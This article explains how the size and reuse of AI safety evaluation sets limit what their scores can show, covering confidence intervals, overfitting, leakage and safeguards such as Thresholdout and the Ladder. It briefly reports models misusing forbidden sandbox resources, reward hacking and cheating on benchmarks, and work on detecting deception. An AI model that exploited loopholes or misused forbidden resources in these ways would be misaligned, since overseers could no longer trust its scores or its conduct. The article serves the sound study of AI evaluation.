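# Small, Reused Evaluation Sets and the Validity of AI Safety Claims

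## What an evaluation set is asked to show

An evaluation set is a fixed collection of test items that developers or outside researchers use to score an AI system. For a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, an item may be a question, a request for help with a crime or a job to carry out on a computer. Companies rely on the scores to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to put around it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, explains in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that when it calls a model safer than the one before, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built.

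Those sets are often small, with a few dozen to a few hundred items, and developers use them repeatedly. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, describes company policies that typically schedule evaluations during training, before release and after it. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates both models and safeguards at each stage. This makes practical sense because a fault is easier to fix during training than after release, but it also means that earlier scores partly shape the finished model. Adaptive reuse means consulting the same evaluation set repeatedly while basing later choices on earlier results.

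The items in an evaluation set matter mainly as evidence for a safety claim, which states how often a system misbehaves, or how often a detector misses misbehaviour, under stated conditions of use. That use is in the future and involves inputs that no one has written yet, so the claim must always be inferred from the items. This inference can fail in several ways that look identical on a results page.

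### Training, validation and test data

Dividing data into three parts is a standard precaution in machine learning, and it long predates chatbots. Developers train the model on the training data, then use the validation data, also called the development set, to compare versions and choose settings. They leave the test data alone until the end and score the finished model on it once. A held-out set consists of items that played no part in building or choosing the system being tested.

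*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the practice of scoring models on unseen data to DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the late 1980s, after two decades of grand promises from AI laboratories, the agency turned to narrow, concrete problems with public training data and a hidden set for scoring.

The terms "training set", "validation set" and "test set" describe how data is used, and that use can change without anyone renaming the file. If a team scores its model on the "test set" after every training run and keeps the changes that improved the score, it is using the file as validation data.

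### From a score to a claim

Suppose a developer writes 200 harmful requests, sends them to a model and counts how many it helps with. Call the count k and the number of requests n. The score is k/n. Behind it stand two other rates, which the developer cannot observe. One is p, the rate at which the model would help if the same people went on writing requests in the same way forever. The other is q, the rate among the harmful requests that users will actually send. The safety claim concerns q. The distance between score and claim splits in two:

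k/n − q = (k/n − p) + (p − q)

Freiesleben and Zezulka call the step from k/n to p a generalisation inference, and they give three conditions that together suffice for it: the items are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one source, and there are enough of them to give a confidence interval of acceptable width. None of these is strictly necessary. Adaptive reuse, for instance, makes the items less independent of the model, but Freiesleben and Zezulka note that this does not always ruin the estimate. It can still widen the margin of error considerably, so more items are needed for the same precision.

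Inferring q from p requires a different kind of premise, about how the items resemble the world. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that if a model answers 60 percent of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set, one can predict a similar result on other questions from that set, but real tasks do not come from the set. The issue is what social scientists call construct validity. *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, defines this as the degree to which a test provides evidence about the real phenomenon it is meant to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) singles out the part that matters most for safety, which is whether a score predicts performance in deployment.

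Sometimes testers push p away from q on purpose. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports on Siren, an evaluation in which Anthropic gave its models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) with useful but forbidden resources within reach. Claude Mythos 5 misused these resources in 25.8 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7 percent, and the Claude 5.5 series and Mythos 5.2 in between 0.6 and 1.6 percent. The models ran without the protections that ship with the products, and the rates do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in everyday use, but they do support a more modest comparison between models.

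### Three kinds of claim, and what counts as a case

A developer's claim that a model rarely misbehaves is a claim about propensity, or what the model tends to do. Anthropic's guidance treats safety evaluations as tests of propensity that check whether the model did the right thing given a particular input. A case is usually a prompt and its response, but it can also be a whole conversation. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Anthropic's preference for simulated conversations in which one bad response fails the entire exchange. Under that rule, 200 conversations of ten turns each count as 200 cases, not 2,000.

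The developer also has to decide what counts as a failure. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test of harmful requests. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic therefore asks researchers to count needless refusals as failures, along with harmful answers.

A different claim is that the model lacks a dangerous capability, meaning that it could not do the harmful thing even if someone tried hard to make it. For this claim, each test case is a task, such as finding a planted weakness in a piece of software. According to Anthropic's engineering guidance, testing an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) means testing the model together with its harness, the software that feeds it inputs and carries out its tool calls.

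One success proves that the capability exists, but any number of failures may only show that the testers did not find the right approach. Barnett and Thiergart describe a set of software-exploitation problems on which GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded with 5 percent of one class of vulnerability. Other researchers then put the same model into a better harness, and it succeeded with 71 percent on the first attempt and with all of them when it could retry. Anyone who had taken 5 percent as the model's limit would have been badly wrong, and testing more problems of the same kind in the original harness would have made them more confident in that mistake.

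The remaining claim is that a detector finds hidden misbehaviour, such as deception, without raising too many false alarms. A detector is a method that scores a transcript or a model for such misbehaviour. To test the claim, researchers need both bad and harmless cases, and they need to know which is which. Each case is often a transcript. But if the question is whether a model has a hidden aim, each case is a whole model. A thousand transcripts from one model with that aim still count as one case, so a study with many transcripts can have very few cases.

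A hypothetical detector scores 200 transcripts, 50 of which contain deception. It flags every transcript that scores above a chosen threshold.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception present | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 15 | 135 | 150 |
| Total | 55 | 145 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of bad cases that the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 80 percent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 15 of 150, or 10 percent. The base rate is the share of all cases that are bad. It is 25 percent here because the researchers chose to include that many bad cases, and it may be far lower in real use. Sensitivity is calculated from only the 50 bad transcripts, even though the set contains 200.

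Both figures change with the threshold, so researchers often report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random bad case above a random harmless one. The table's transcripts form 50 × 150 = 7,500 pairs of one bad and one harmless case. If the bad case scores higher in 6,900 of them, AUROC is 0.92. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC measures only ranking, so anyone running the detector still needs a threshold and the two rates at that threshold.

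### Where the result goes: the safety case

Companies rarely rely on test results alone to argue that a system is safe. The usual model is the safety case, a structured, documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. AI companies are only beginning to use them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and described full safety cases as an aspiration.

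*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a test score can support a safety claim. The template argues that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack because it lacks the skill. It breaks that broad claim into specific dangers, for example that the model lets a "technical non-expert" find weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity could. Nobody can test that directly, so the template substitutes the testable claim that the model does not score above the apprentice's level on a suite of hacking exercises. The substitution holds only if the exercises and test conditions represent real attacks, which the template records as a side-claim that needs its own support. The template also lists "defeaters", or ways the argument may fail, including that evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks the system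 does badly on.

The template covers inability arguments. Goemans and colleagues mention two other kinds, control (existing safeguards would stop the harm) and trustworthiness (the model could do harm but consistently does not). The three correspond roughly to the claims above, since capability tests support inability arguments, propensity tests support trustworthiness arguments, and detectors are one of the safeguards in a control argument.

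A poor test does more damage the more a safety argument depends on it. The Goemans template relies mostly on the exercises. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on a wider range of evidence. Its argument about misalignment, meaning models with aims their developers did not intend, has eight main claims. The alignment assessment supports one of them, that severe misalignment of an unknown and pervasive kind is very unlikely, and arguments from earlier models and from the training process also support that claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) leaves reviewers to judge how far each piece of evidence supports its claim. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) want developers to publish and defend the assumptions that connect evidence to claims, including that testers have thought of every relevant threat and have drawn out everything the model can do. They doubt that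 anyone can currently justify many of these assumptions.

### One refusal test and four ways to be wrong

If the developer sends the 200 harmful requests to the model after each of forty training runs, four things can go wrong. Any one of them can happen even when everything else is in order.

Overfitting to the evaluation set means scoring better on the reused items than on fresh items from the same source. Suppose all forty versions of the model would help with 5 percent of such requests, each on its own random selection. The counts will scatter around ten out of 200. If the developer releases the version with the lowest count, that count will most likely be about four, and the developer will report 2 percent for a model whose true rate is 5 percent. The error comes from picking the luckiest run, and it occurs even though no request has entered the training data and users may send exactly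 the kind of request that the set contains. A larger set reduces the error; with 2,000 requests, the best of forty would typically show about 4 percent.

Leakage means that information about the test items has reached the model, the detector or its training data. It can happen even if the test set is never reused. For example, if someone posts the 200 requests online with model refusals attached and the next round of training includes them, the model learns to refuse those 200. It then helps with none of them the first time anyone runs the test, but still helps with 5 percent of new requests. A larger set does not prevent this. If all of a 20,000-item set has leaked, the model also helps with none of the requests, and the result looks more convincing because the set is larger. Only fresh items help, and Business Standard reports that Anthropic recommends new and varied test data for this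 reason.

On a capability test, both of these errors tend to run in the opposite direction. A model that has memorised the answers to hacking exercises looks more dangerous than it is, which is the safer mistake when the claim is that the model lacks an ability. Goemans and colleagues even tell evaluators to keep refining their prompts and tools on a development set until the results stop improving.

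Dataset shift is a difference between the test items and the cases met in use. Suppose the 200 requests are secret and the developer uses them only once, but each is a single, blunt question. In an example from Anthropic, retold by Business Standard, a user who wants to run a romance scam instead asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative, and reveals the purpose piece by piece. The model may refuse nearly all the blunt requests but comply with the gradual ones. In the notation above, k/n would then be a good estimate of p, but p would be far from q. Another 2,000 blunt questions would make the estimate of p more precise without bringing p any closer to q. A set of the same size that included long conversations would give a better estimate of q.

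Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and it matters once a program does the grading. Suppose the developer has a second model read each of the 200 responses and state the probability that it is harmful. The model gives 20 responses a probability of 10 percent and the rest close to zero, so the developer expects two harmful responses and reports a rate of 1 percent. Human readers find eight harmful responses, all among those 20, so the true rate is 4 percent. The requests were fresh, secret and typical of use, and the grader ranked the responses well enough to earn a high AUROC, but its probabilities were too low by a factor of four. They would be too low by the same factor on 2,000 responses. A larger set can, however, give people more responses to label, and with enough labels the developer can measure the error and correct for it.

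The developer can distinguish some of these problems with little effort by writing 200 new requests the same way as the old ones and testing the model on them. If the model does much worse on the new requests, the likely cause is overfitting or leakage, though the drop alone isn't enough to determine which. If dataset shift is the only problem, the model will do just as well on the new requests as on the old, and the developer will learn nothing about the slow scam.

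## What theory says about a small set used once

Under the best test conditions, the items are new, they resemble real use exactly, and the developer runs them once on one finished model. Even then, a small set leaves room for error, because a model that misbehaves can pass a short test by luck.

### No failures in n trials

Let p be the model's true failure rate, and suppose the n items are independent trials. The model passes one item with probability 1 − p and all n with probability (1 − p)^n. If it fails 1 percent of the time, it passes all 100 items in 37 percent of tests (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). A model that fails 10 percent of the time would pass all 100 about once in 38,000 tests.

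Statisticians turn this into an upper bound by finding the rate at which a clean score becomes rare, where "rare" by convention means 5 percent. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any higher failure rate would produce a clean score less than 5 percent of the time. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

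| Trials, no failures | Exact upper bound | Rule of three | Failures per million uses at the exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 12% | 113,000 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% | 2,990 |

The last column gives an upper bound, and the true number may be zero. The bound applies only to uses that resemble the test items. If one conversation in a thousand gives the model an opening to misbehave in this way, the bound per million conversations is a thousand times lower. A single failure in 100 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to 4.7 percent. Testing many versions of a model and choosing the one with the fewest failures would make the bound too low.

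A developer who wants to claim fewer than one failure per million uses needs about three million clean trials. Nobody writes that many test conversations by hand, so a clean score on a hand-written set can only be a small part of the argument that a failure is very rare. By the same arithmetic, a detector that catches all 25 deceptive transcripts in a study may still miss 11 percent of such transcripts in the long run.

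The "95 percent" describes the method. If many developers ran such tests and calculated their bounds this way, at least 95 percent of the bounds would lie at or above the true rate. It does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that this model's rate is below the bound. That claim would require a prior, an assumption about which rates were plausible before the test. If every rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally plausible beforehand, the bound after 25 clean trials is 10.9 percent instead of 11.3, so the distinction makes little practical difference in this case.

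### Why the usual error bars fail

Most tests produce some failures, so the developer usually needs an interval with both a lower and an upper bound. The usual formula takes the observed rate s and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended this kind of error bar when most published scores had none. Two of the three benchmarks in his opening example have thousands of questions, enough for the approximation to work well, but the third has 164.

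The formula can be badly wrong on small sets. With no failures in 25 trials, s is zero and the formula gives an interval from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never fails. With one failure in 25, the interval runs from −3.7 to 11.7 percent, which includes impossible negative failure rates.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions to measure how often each kind of interval contained the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1 and generated 200 test results for each rate at each size. At 100 questions, the usual 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results thousands of times, also fell short of 95 percent.

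The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over all possible rates, but safety tests mostly measure rates near zero, where the shortfall can be much larger. A model that fails 1 percent of the time will have no failures in 37 percent of 100-item tests. In those tests the interval collapses to zero and excludes the true rate, so the supposed 95 percent interval contains the true rate only about 63 percent of the time.

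The exact alternative, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, uses the binomial distribution directly. Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts. To find the lower end, look for the success rate at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, which is 6.7 percent. For the upper end, look for the rate at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, which is 65 percent. The interval is everything in between. For one failure in 25 trials, the same procedure gives 0.1 to 20 percent. (With zero failures a two-sided interval puts only 2.5 percent in the upper tail, so its upper end is a little higher than the bound in the table: 13.7 percent for 25 trials.)

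Clopper-Pearson intervals contain the true rate at least 95 percent of the time, and usually more often. Bowyer and colleagues consider them too wide and prefer the Wilson interval, a better approximation from 1927, or a Bayesian interval. For 3 successes in 10, the Wilson interval runs from 11 to 60 percent. Either choice is defensible, though an interval that is slightly too wide does less harm to a safety argument than one that is too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual formula works on large sets, but they argue that nobody can say in advance how large is large enough, and that the better methods take only a line or two of code.

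### Three in ten and six in ten

Results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, show how little ten runs can establish. AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" is a simulated corporate network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts in its first test in 2026. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, also from AISI, reports that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) completed it in 6 of 10.

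Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to establish that the success rate rose, even though the earlier checkpoint succeeded three times and the newer one six. The exact interval is 7 to 65 percent for the earlier checkpoint and 26 to 88 percent for the newer one, so any rate between 26 and 65 percent fits both results. If the two checkpoints were equally capable and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, the successes would split at least as unevenly as three and six about 37 percent of the time. To detect a real difference between 30 and 60 percent four times out of five, AISI would need roughly 40 attempts per checkpoint. That is expensive when a single attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

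Overlapping intervals don't show that the checkpoints are equal, either. The newer checkpoint also completed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. It is probably stronger, but the results on The Last Ones alone are weak evidence of that.

Equal counts need the same caution. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and The Decoder ran the headline *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. But three successes each would be consistent with true success rates of 10 percent for one model and 60 percent for the other. Other tests give more support for a match. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* mentions sceptics who note that the two models do about equally well on several other cyber benchmarks.

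Ten attempts are even less useful for supporting a claim that a model lacks a capability. If Mythos Preview had failed all ten, the upper bound on its success rate would still have been 26 percent, and a much lower rate would be enough for an attacker who can retry.

### Repeated runs and new scenarios

All these intervals describe attempts on one network. The ten attempts on The Last Ones share the same machines and planted weaknesses. Whether the model knows the trick that one step requires therefore affects every attempt, and not knowing it can stop the model each time. Something similar happened on Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment. In its first test there, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range, so AISI learned little about its skill with industrial systems. A thousand more attempts on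 The Last Ones would measure the success rate on that network very precisely but leave the rate on other networks as uncertain as before.

Most evaluation sets lie somewhere between one scenario with many runs and many scenarios with one run each. The effective sample size is the number of independent items that would carry as much information as the correlated items at hand. For s scenarios with m runs each it is

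effective sample size = s × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same scenario. If ρ is 0, each run adds as much information as a new scenario would. If ρ is 1, every run of a scenario ends the same way and the repeats add no information. The denominator is the design effect, which survey statisticians use when they interview several people in each of a few villages instead of sampling people from across the whole country.

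With 25 scenarios, 20 runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the developer has 500 results. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the effective sample size is 500/10.5, or about 48. More runs per scenario would barely help, because the effective size can never exceed s/ρ, which is 25/0.5 = 50 here. Spreading the same 500 runs over 50 scenarios, with ten runs each, would raise the effective size to about 91.

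Miller reaches the same limit by dividing the uncertainty in a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from randomness in the model's answers. Asking each question again reduces only the second part. In his worked example, where the questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, endless repetition removes at most two thirds of the variance. That corresponds to a correlation of one third, so each question is worth at most three independent ones. He also warns against pooling all the answers as if they were independent. On a reading test with several questions per passage, his correction for related questions tripled the error bar.

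Whether 0.5 is a realistic correlation depends heavily on the test. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the correlation between different problems from the same source. It was 0.74 for school mathematics problems that share a template but use different numbers, and about 0.037 for software tasks from the same code repository. For mathematics, Qiu compared sets of 100 problems drawn from 100 templates with sets of the same size drawn from only ten. With ten templates, the standard deviation of the score rose from 2.7 to 9.2 percentage points, but the usual error bars stayed about as wide, so nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true score only 51 percent of the time. The effect was much smaller for software, where 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

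Neither benchmark tests safety, and Qiu cautions that the correlation is specific to each pairing of model and benchmark, so nobody should copy his values into a test of deception. If a model passes all 500 runs of a safety test, the results contain no variation from which to estimate ρ. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.6 percent if the runs are independent, about 6 percent if they carry as much information as 48 independent runs, and 11 percent if they carry as much as 25. The developer has to estimate ρ from other data, and Qiu suggests using earlier models' results on the same items.

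AISI addresses this problem in its larger suite of shorter hacking tasks by resampling the tasks as well as the runs within each task when it calculates error bars. It also leaves the ranges out of its trend estimates because it has only two of them. But only six tasks in the suite take a human expert eight hours or more. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint solved all six on every run. If each task counts as one observation, that result is compatible with the checkpoint failing to solve up to 39 percent of similar tasks.

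### A rate of 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios

In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public tracker that compares models on 17 benchmarks. One of them measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a high score without doing the task. Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the same figure. Neither article gives the number of runs, so the figure is hard to interpret.

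Gray Swan must have run the scenarios more than once if it scored each run as a pass or a fail, because 25 such runs can only give 0 percent, 4 percent, 8 percent and so on. The smallest equal number of runs that gives 0.8 percent is five per scenario, with one failure in 125. For illustration, suppose there were 20 per scenario, with four failures in 500. (The real number is probably different: two Claude models scored 4.1 percent, and no whole number of failures in 500 gives that.)

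Treating the 500 runs as independent gives an exact confidence interval of 0.2 to 2.0 percent for the failure rate. If runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the 500 runs give only as much information as 48 independent ones, and the interval widens to between almost zero and about 9 percent. If all four failures came from one scenario, Gray Swan found one situation in 25 where the model sometimes cheats, and the share of such situations could be anywhere from 0.1 to 20 percent. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a similar average for OpenAI's older o3 model, which reward hacked in 0.7 percent of runs across a suite called HCAS. An average over runs can't distinguish a model that cheats rarely on every task from one that cheats regularly on a few.

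The tracker's large differences hold up under this treatment. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8 percent, and even if its runs were equivalent to only 25 independent items, the interval would stay above 40 percent. The gap between 0.8 percent and the 4.1 percent of the Claude models is much less certain. Gray Swan could estimate this gap more precisely by comparing the models scenario by scenario, as Miller recommends, because differences in scenario difficulty would then largely cancel out.

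### What no interval covers

An interval accounts for chance in which items the testers drew and how the model responded. Miller asks readers to imagine that the questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen population. In practice, someone wrote the 25 scenarios, and the interval does not account for any dataset shift between them and real use.

When AISI reports its results, it says that its estimates hold for tasks similar to those in its suite, and that its ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Six successes in ten runs therefore support a claim about small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered. More runs would not extend that claim to a well-defended bank.

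A second test of the same behaviour gives some idea of how much the choice of items can matter. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that also measures how often models take forbidden shortcuts. Claude Opus 5.5 cheats 11 percent of the time on CheatBench, against 4.1 percent on Gray Swan's scenarios. Part of the gap may be chance, and the two organisations may define cheating differently. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit the behaviour. How often a model cheats in use therefore depends partly on what customers write in their prompts, and neither test sampled customers' prompts.

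## What theory says about a set used many times

Choosing the best of several versions makes the winner look better than it is, as in the earlier example of forty training runs. Suppose a developer tests fifty candidate models on the same 100 items, and each has a true failure rate of 10 percent. The lowest of the fifty failure counts will average 3.9, although the expected count for each model is 10.

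The usual upper bound does not correct this error. Four failures in 100 give an exact 95 percent upper bound of 8.9 percent, which is below the true rate. The lowest failure count is four or less in about 70 percent of such comparisons, so the bound falls below the true rate that often, when it should do so at most 5 percent of the time. These figures assume that the models fail independently. Successive versions of one model tend to fail on the same items, which makes the bias smaller.

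If the developer discloses having tried fifty models, the upper bound is easy to correct. The 5 percent allowance for error has to cover all fifty, so each model gets 0.1 percent. The upper bound after four failures then rises from 8.9 to 14.0 percent, which is a weak but valid claim.

### Models fixed in advance

A general formula exists for any number of models k, provided that the developer fixed all of them before seeing any results. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of n independent results is likely to stray from its true value, and the union bound adds up the chances of error across the models. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, combine the two:

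P(at least one of the k scores is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

Setting the right side to 5 percent and solving for ε gives a margin of √(ln(40k) / 2n). The margins for a 200-item set are as follows.

| Models fixed in advance | Margin with 200 items | Items needed to keep the margin at 9.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 points | 200 |
| 50 | 13.8 points | 412 |
| 1,000 | 16.3 points | 575 |
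| 1,000,000 | 20.9 points | 949 |

The formula holds for every possible true rate, so its margin is wider than necessary for rates near zero, where scores vary less. Still, the table shows how little precision a developer loses by testing extra models under this condition. The margin depends on the logarithm of k, so a developer could test a million models on a set less than five times as large as the one needed for a single model.

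### Models that depend on earlier scores

Hoeffding's inequality requires the developer to choose the model independently of the sample. Adaptive reuse breaks this condition because each new model depends partly on the items used to test it, so the inequality no longer applies. The study of this situation is called adaptive data analysis, and its founding paper is *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014).

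When a developer uses earlier scores to build later models, k must count every model the developer could have built, because different scores would have led to different models and the bound has to cover those too. Suppose the developer follows a fixed rule and learns only whether each model beat the previous one. Ten such yes-or-no answers allow up to 2^10 = 1,024 possible eleventh models, so the margin for the eleventh model on a 200-item set is about 16 points, the same as for 1,000 models fixed in advance. If the developer sees exact scores instead, each test has 201 possible results, ten tests have 201^10 possible histories, and the margin for the eleventh model is 38 points.

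A margin of 38 points is a worst case, and most developers will have far smaller errors. But large errors can occur, and producing one takes very little skill. A related line of work bounds the error by the length of the shortest description of what the developer learned.

### A majority vote of coin flips

Blum and Hardt studied competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to predict hidden labels, each of them 0 or 1 in the simplest case. A public leaderboard shows every team's score on part of the hidden labels, and teams may submit again and again. Blum and Hardt describe an attack that climbs this leaderboard without any knowledge of the problem. With 4,000 labels behind the leaderboard and 1,000 submissions to spend, it goes like this:

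1. Fill in 1,000 answer sheets by flipping a coin for every label.
2. Submit them all and write down the scores. Each will be close to 50 percent, give or take 0.8 points.
3. Throw away every sheet that scored below 50 percent. The remaining 500 or so average 50.6 percent.
4. Make one last sheet by taking, for each label, the majority vote of the sheets that remain.

The last sheet gets about 61 percent of the leaderboard's labels right. Each surviving sheet agrees with those hidden labels only 0.6 percentage points more often than chance, but this small advantage adds up over 500 votes while most of the randomness cancels out. On labels not used in the leaderboard's scores, the last sheet is right half the time, because the votes contain no information about them. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 leaderboard labels and 8,000 in reserve, and found that the leaderboard score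 was strongly inflated while the reserve score stayed at chance.

Picking the best of the 1,000 sheets would have yielded only about 52.6 percent. Selection inflates a score roughly in proportion to √(log k / n), whereas the vote inflates it in proportion to √(k/n), and only the attack's last submission depends on earlier scores. Because the vote's effect depends on the ratio of submissions to labels, the same number of submissions inflates scores more on a small set. If a detector's evaluation set has 200 labelled transcripts, a vote over 200 random submissions can produce a "detector" that gets 71 percent of them right but does no better than chance on new transcripts.

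Rounding the scores is a weak defence. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack works as long as the published scores are accurate to within 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels and 7 for 200. Kaggle's rounding to five decimal places didn't stop the attack, and rounding a 200-item score to a whole percentage wouldn't either.

An analyst can overfit a held-out set in good faith. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst predicting a yes-or-no label from 10,000 variables, all of them pure noise, with 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases. The analyst finds the variables that correlate with the label in the training data, keeps those whose correlation has the same sign in the held-out data, and combines the strongest 500 into a simple classifier. Although every variable had passed a check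 on data outside the training set, the classifier scored over 63 percent on both the training and held-out data and only 50 percent on fresh data.

### The cost of adaptive questions

If the keeper of a test set answers every question with the exact score, the majority vote shows that the set must grow in proportion to k, the number of adaptive questions, to keep the error constant. The keeper can do better by adding random noise to each answer. The noise must be small compared with the error the keeper will tolerate, but large enough to hide the effect of any single item on the score. With the right noise, a set that grows as the square root of k is enough. No method can beat that rate in the worst case. Allouah and Duchi's *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) credits this 2015 result to Steinke and Ullman.

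When the number of questions rises from 100 to 10,000, the set has to become about 1.6 times as large if the models are fixed in advance. If the questions are adaptive, it has to become ten times as large when well-chosen noise is added to the answers, and a hundred times as large when the answers are exact.

The square-root relationship applies when the keeper of the set guarantees an accurate answer to every question. Two well-known methods allow a set to be used more times by offering a weaker guarantee.

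Dwork and colleagues call their method Thresholdout. The developer has a training set to study freely and can reach the held-out set only through a program. For each question, such as "how often does this model comply with harmful requests?", the program calculates the answer on both sets. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, say 4 points, the program returns the training set answer, and the developer learns only that the two answers are close. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out answer with noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget is used up, the program stops answering. The threshold is also noisy, so that the developer can't learn much by testing differences close to it. With this method, the developer can ask a number of questions exponential in the number of held-out items, as long as they overfit only a limited number of times.

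In the experiment with 10,000 noise variables, Thresholdout kept the classifier from overfitting to the held-out data. In another run, where 20 of the variables carried some information, the analyst still found a good classifier. But the formal guarantee in the main theorem requires about 1.7 million held-out items for 1,000 questions, with accuracy to within 10 points, 95 percent confidence and a budget of one overfitted question. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the settings from their proof for direct use, and they used much looser ones in their experiment.

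The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's method, is simpler. The leaderboard compares each submission with the best score so far and publishes the new score, rounded, only if it beats the record by a fixed margin. Otherwise it repeats the old record, and the developer learns only that the submission wasn't a clear improvement. With a margin of 5 points, there can be at most about twenty new records between 100 percent error and zero, no matter how many models the developer submits, so the number of possible histories stays small. At a fixed accuracy, the set again needs to grow only with the logarithm of k.

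A version of the Ladder that sets its own margin kept the error from the coin-flip attack about as small as selection alone would produce. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the Ladder ranked the teams almost exactly as Kaggle had. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the replay shows that the Ladder does no harm but gives little evidence of how much it helps. The Ladder's guarantee is too loose to be useful at the set sizes common in safety testing. For 1,000 submissions to a 200-item set, the bound allows an error of more than 60 points, even with the best choice of margin.

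In a remark that later researchers took up, Blum and Hardt say that an analyst who uses the test set only to check whether a new model is clearly better than the previous best is following the Ladder without knowing it. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that heavily reused benchmarks often stay useful for longer than worst-case theory suggests, and this way of using test sets would help explain why.

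The Ladder's protection depends on each participant having only one record to beat. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that if a participant opens M accounts, each with its own record, the number of items sufficient for the Ladder grows in proportion to M. Competition rules can forbid extra accounts, but a safety report with twenty sub-scores has many records by design.

### Several notions of best

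Allouah and Duchi ask what happens to the Ladder's protection when a benchmark scores models on d criteria and users choose how to weight them. The leaderboard still only has to report the best score among the models submitted so far, for any weighting a user requests.

One of their examples has two criteria, and lower numbers are better on both. We can treat the criteria as harmful requests and deception, and the numbers as failure rates.

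| Model, in order of submission | Harmful requests | Deception | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| C | 90% | 10% | 50% |

With equal weights, model B sets a record and model C doesn't, so the Ladder would reveal nothing about C. But for a user who cares only about deception, C is the best by 30 points, and the leaderboard has to report C's score. Each of the three models sets a record under some weighting.

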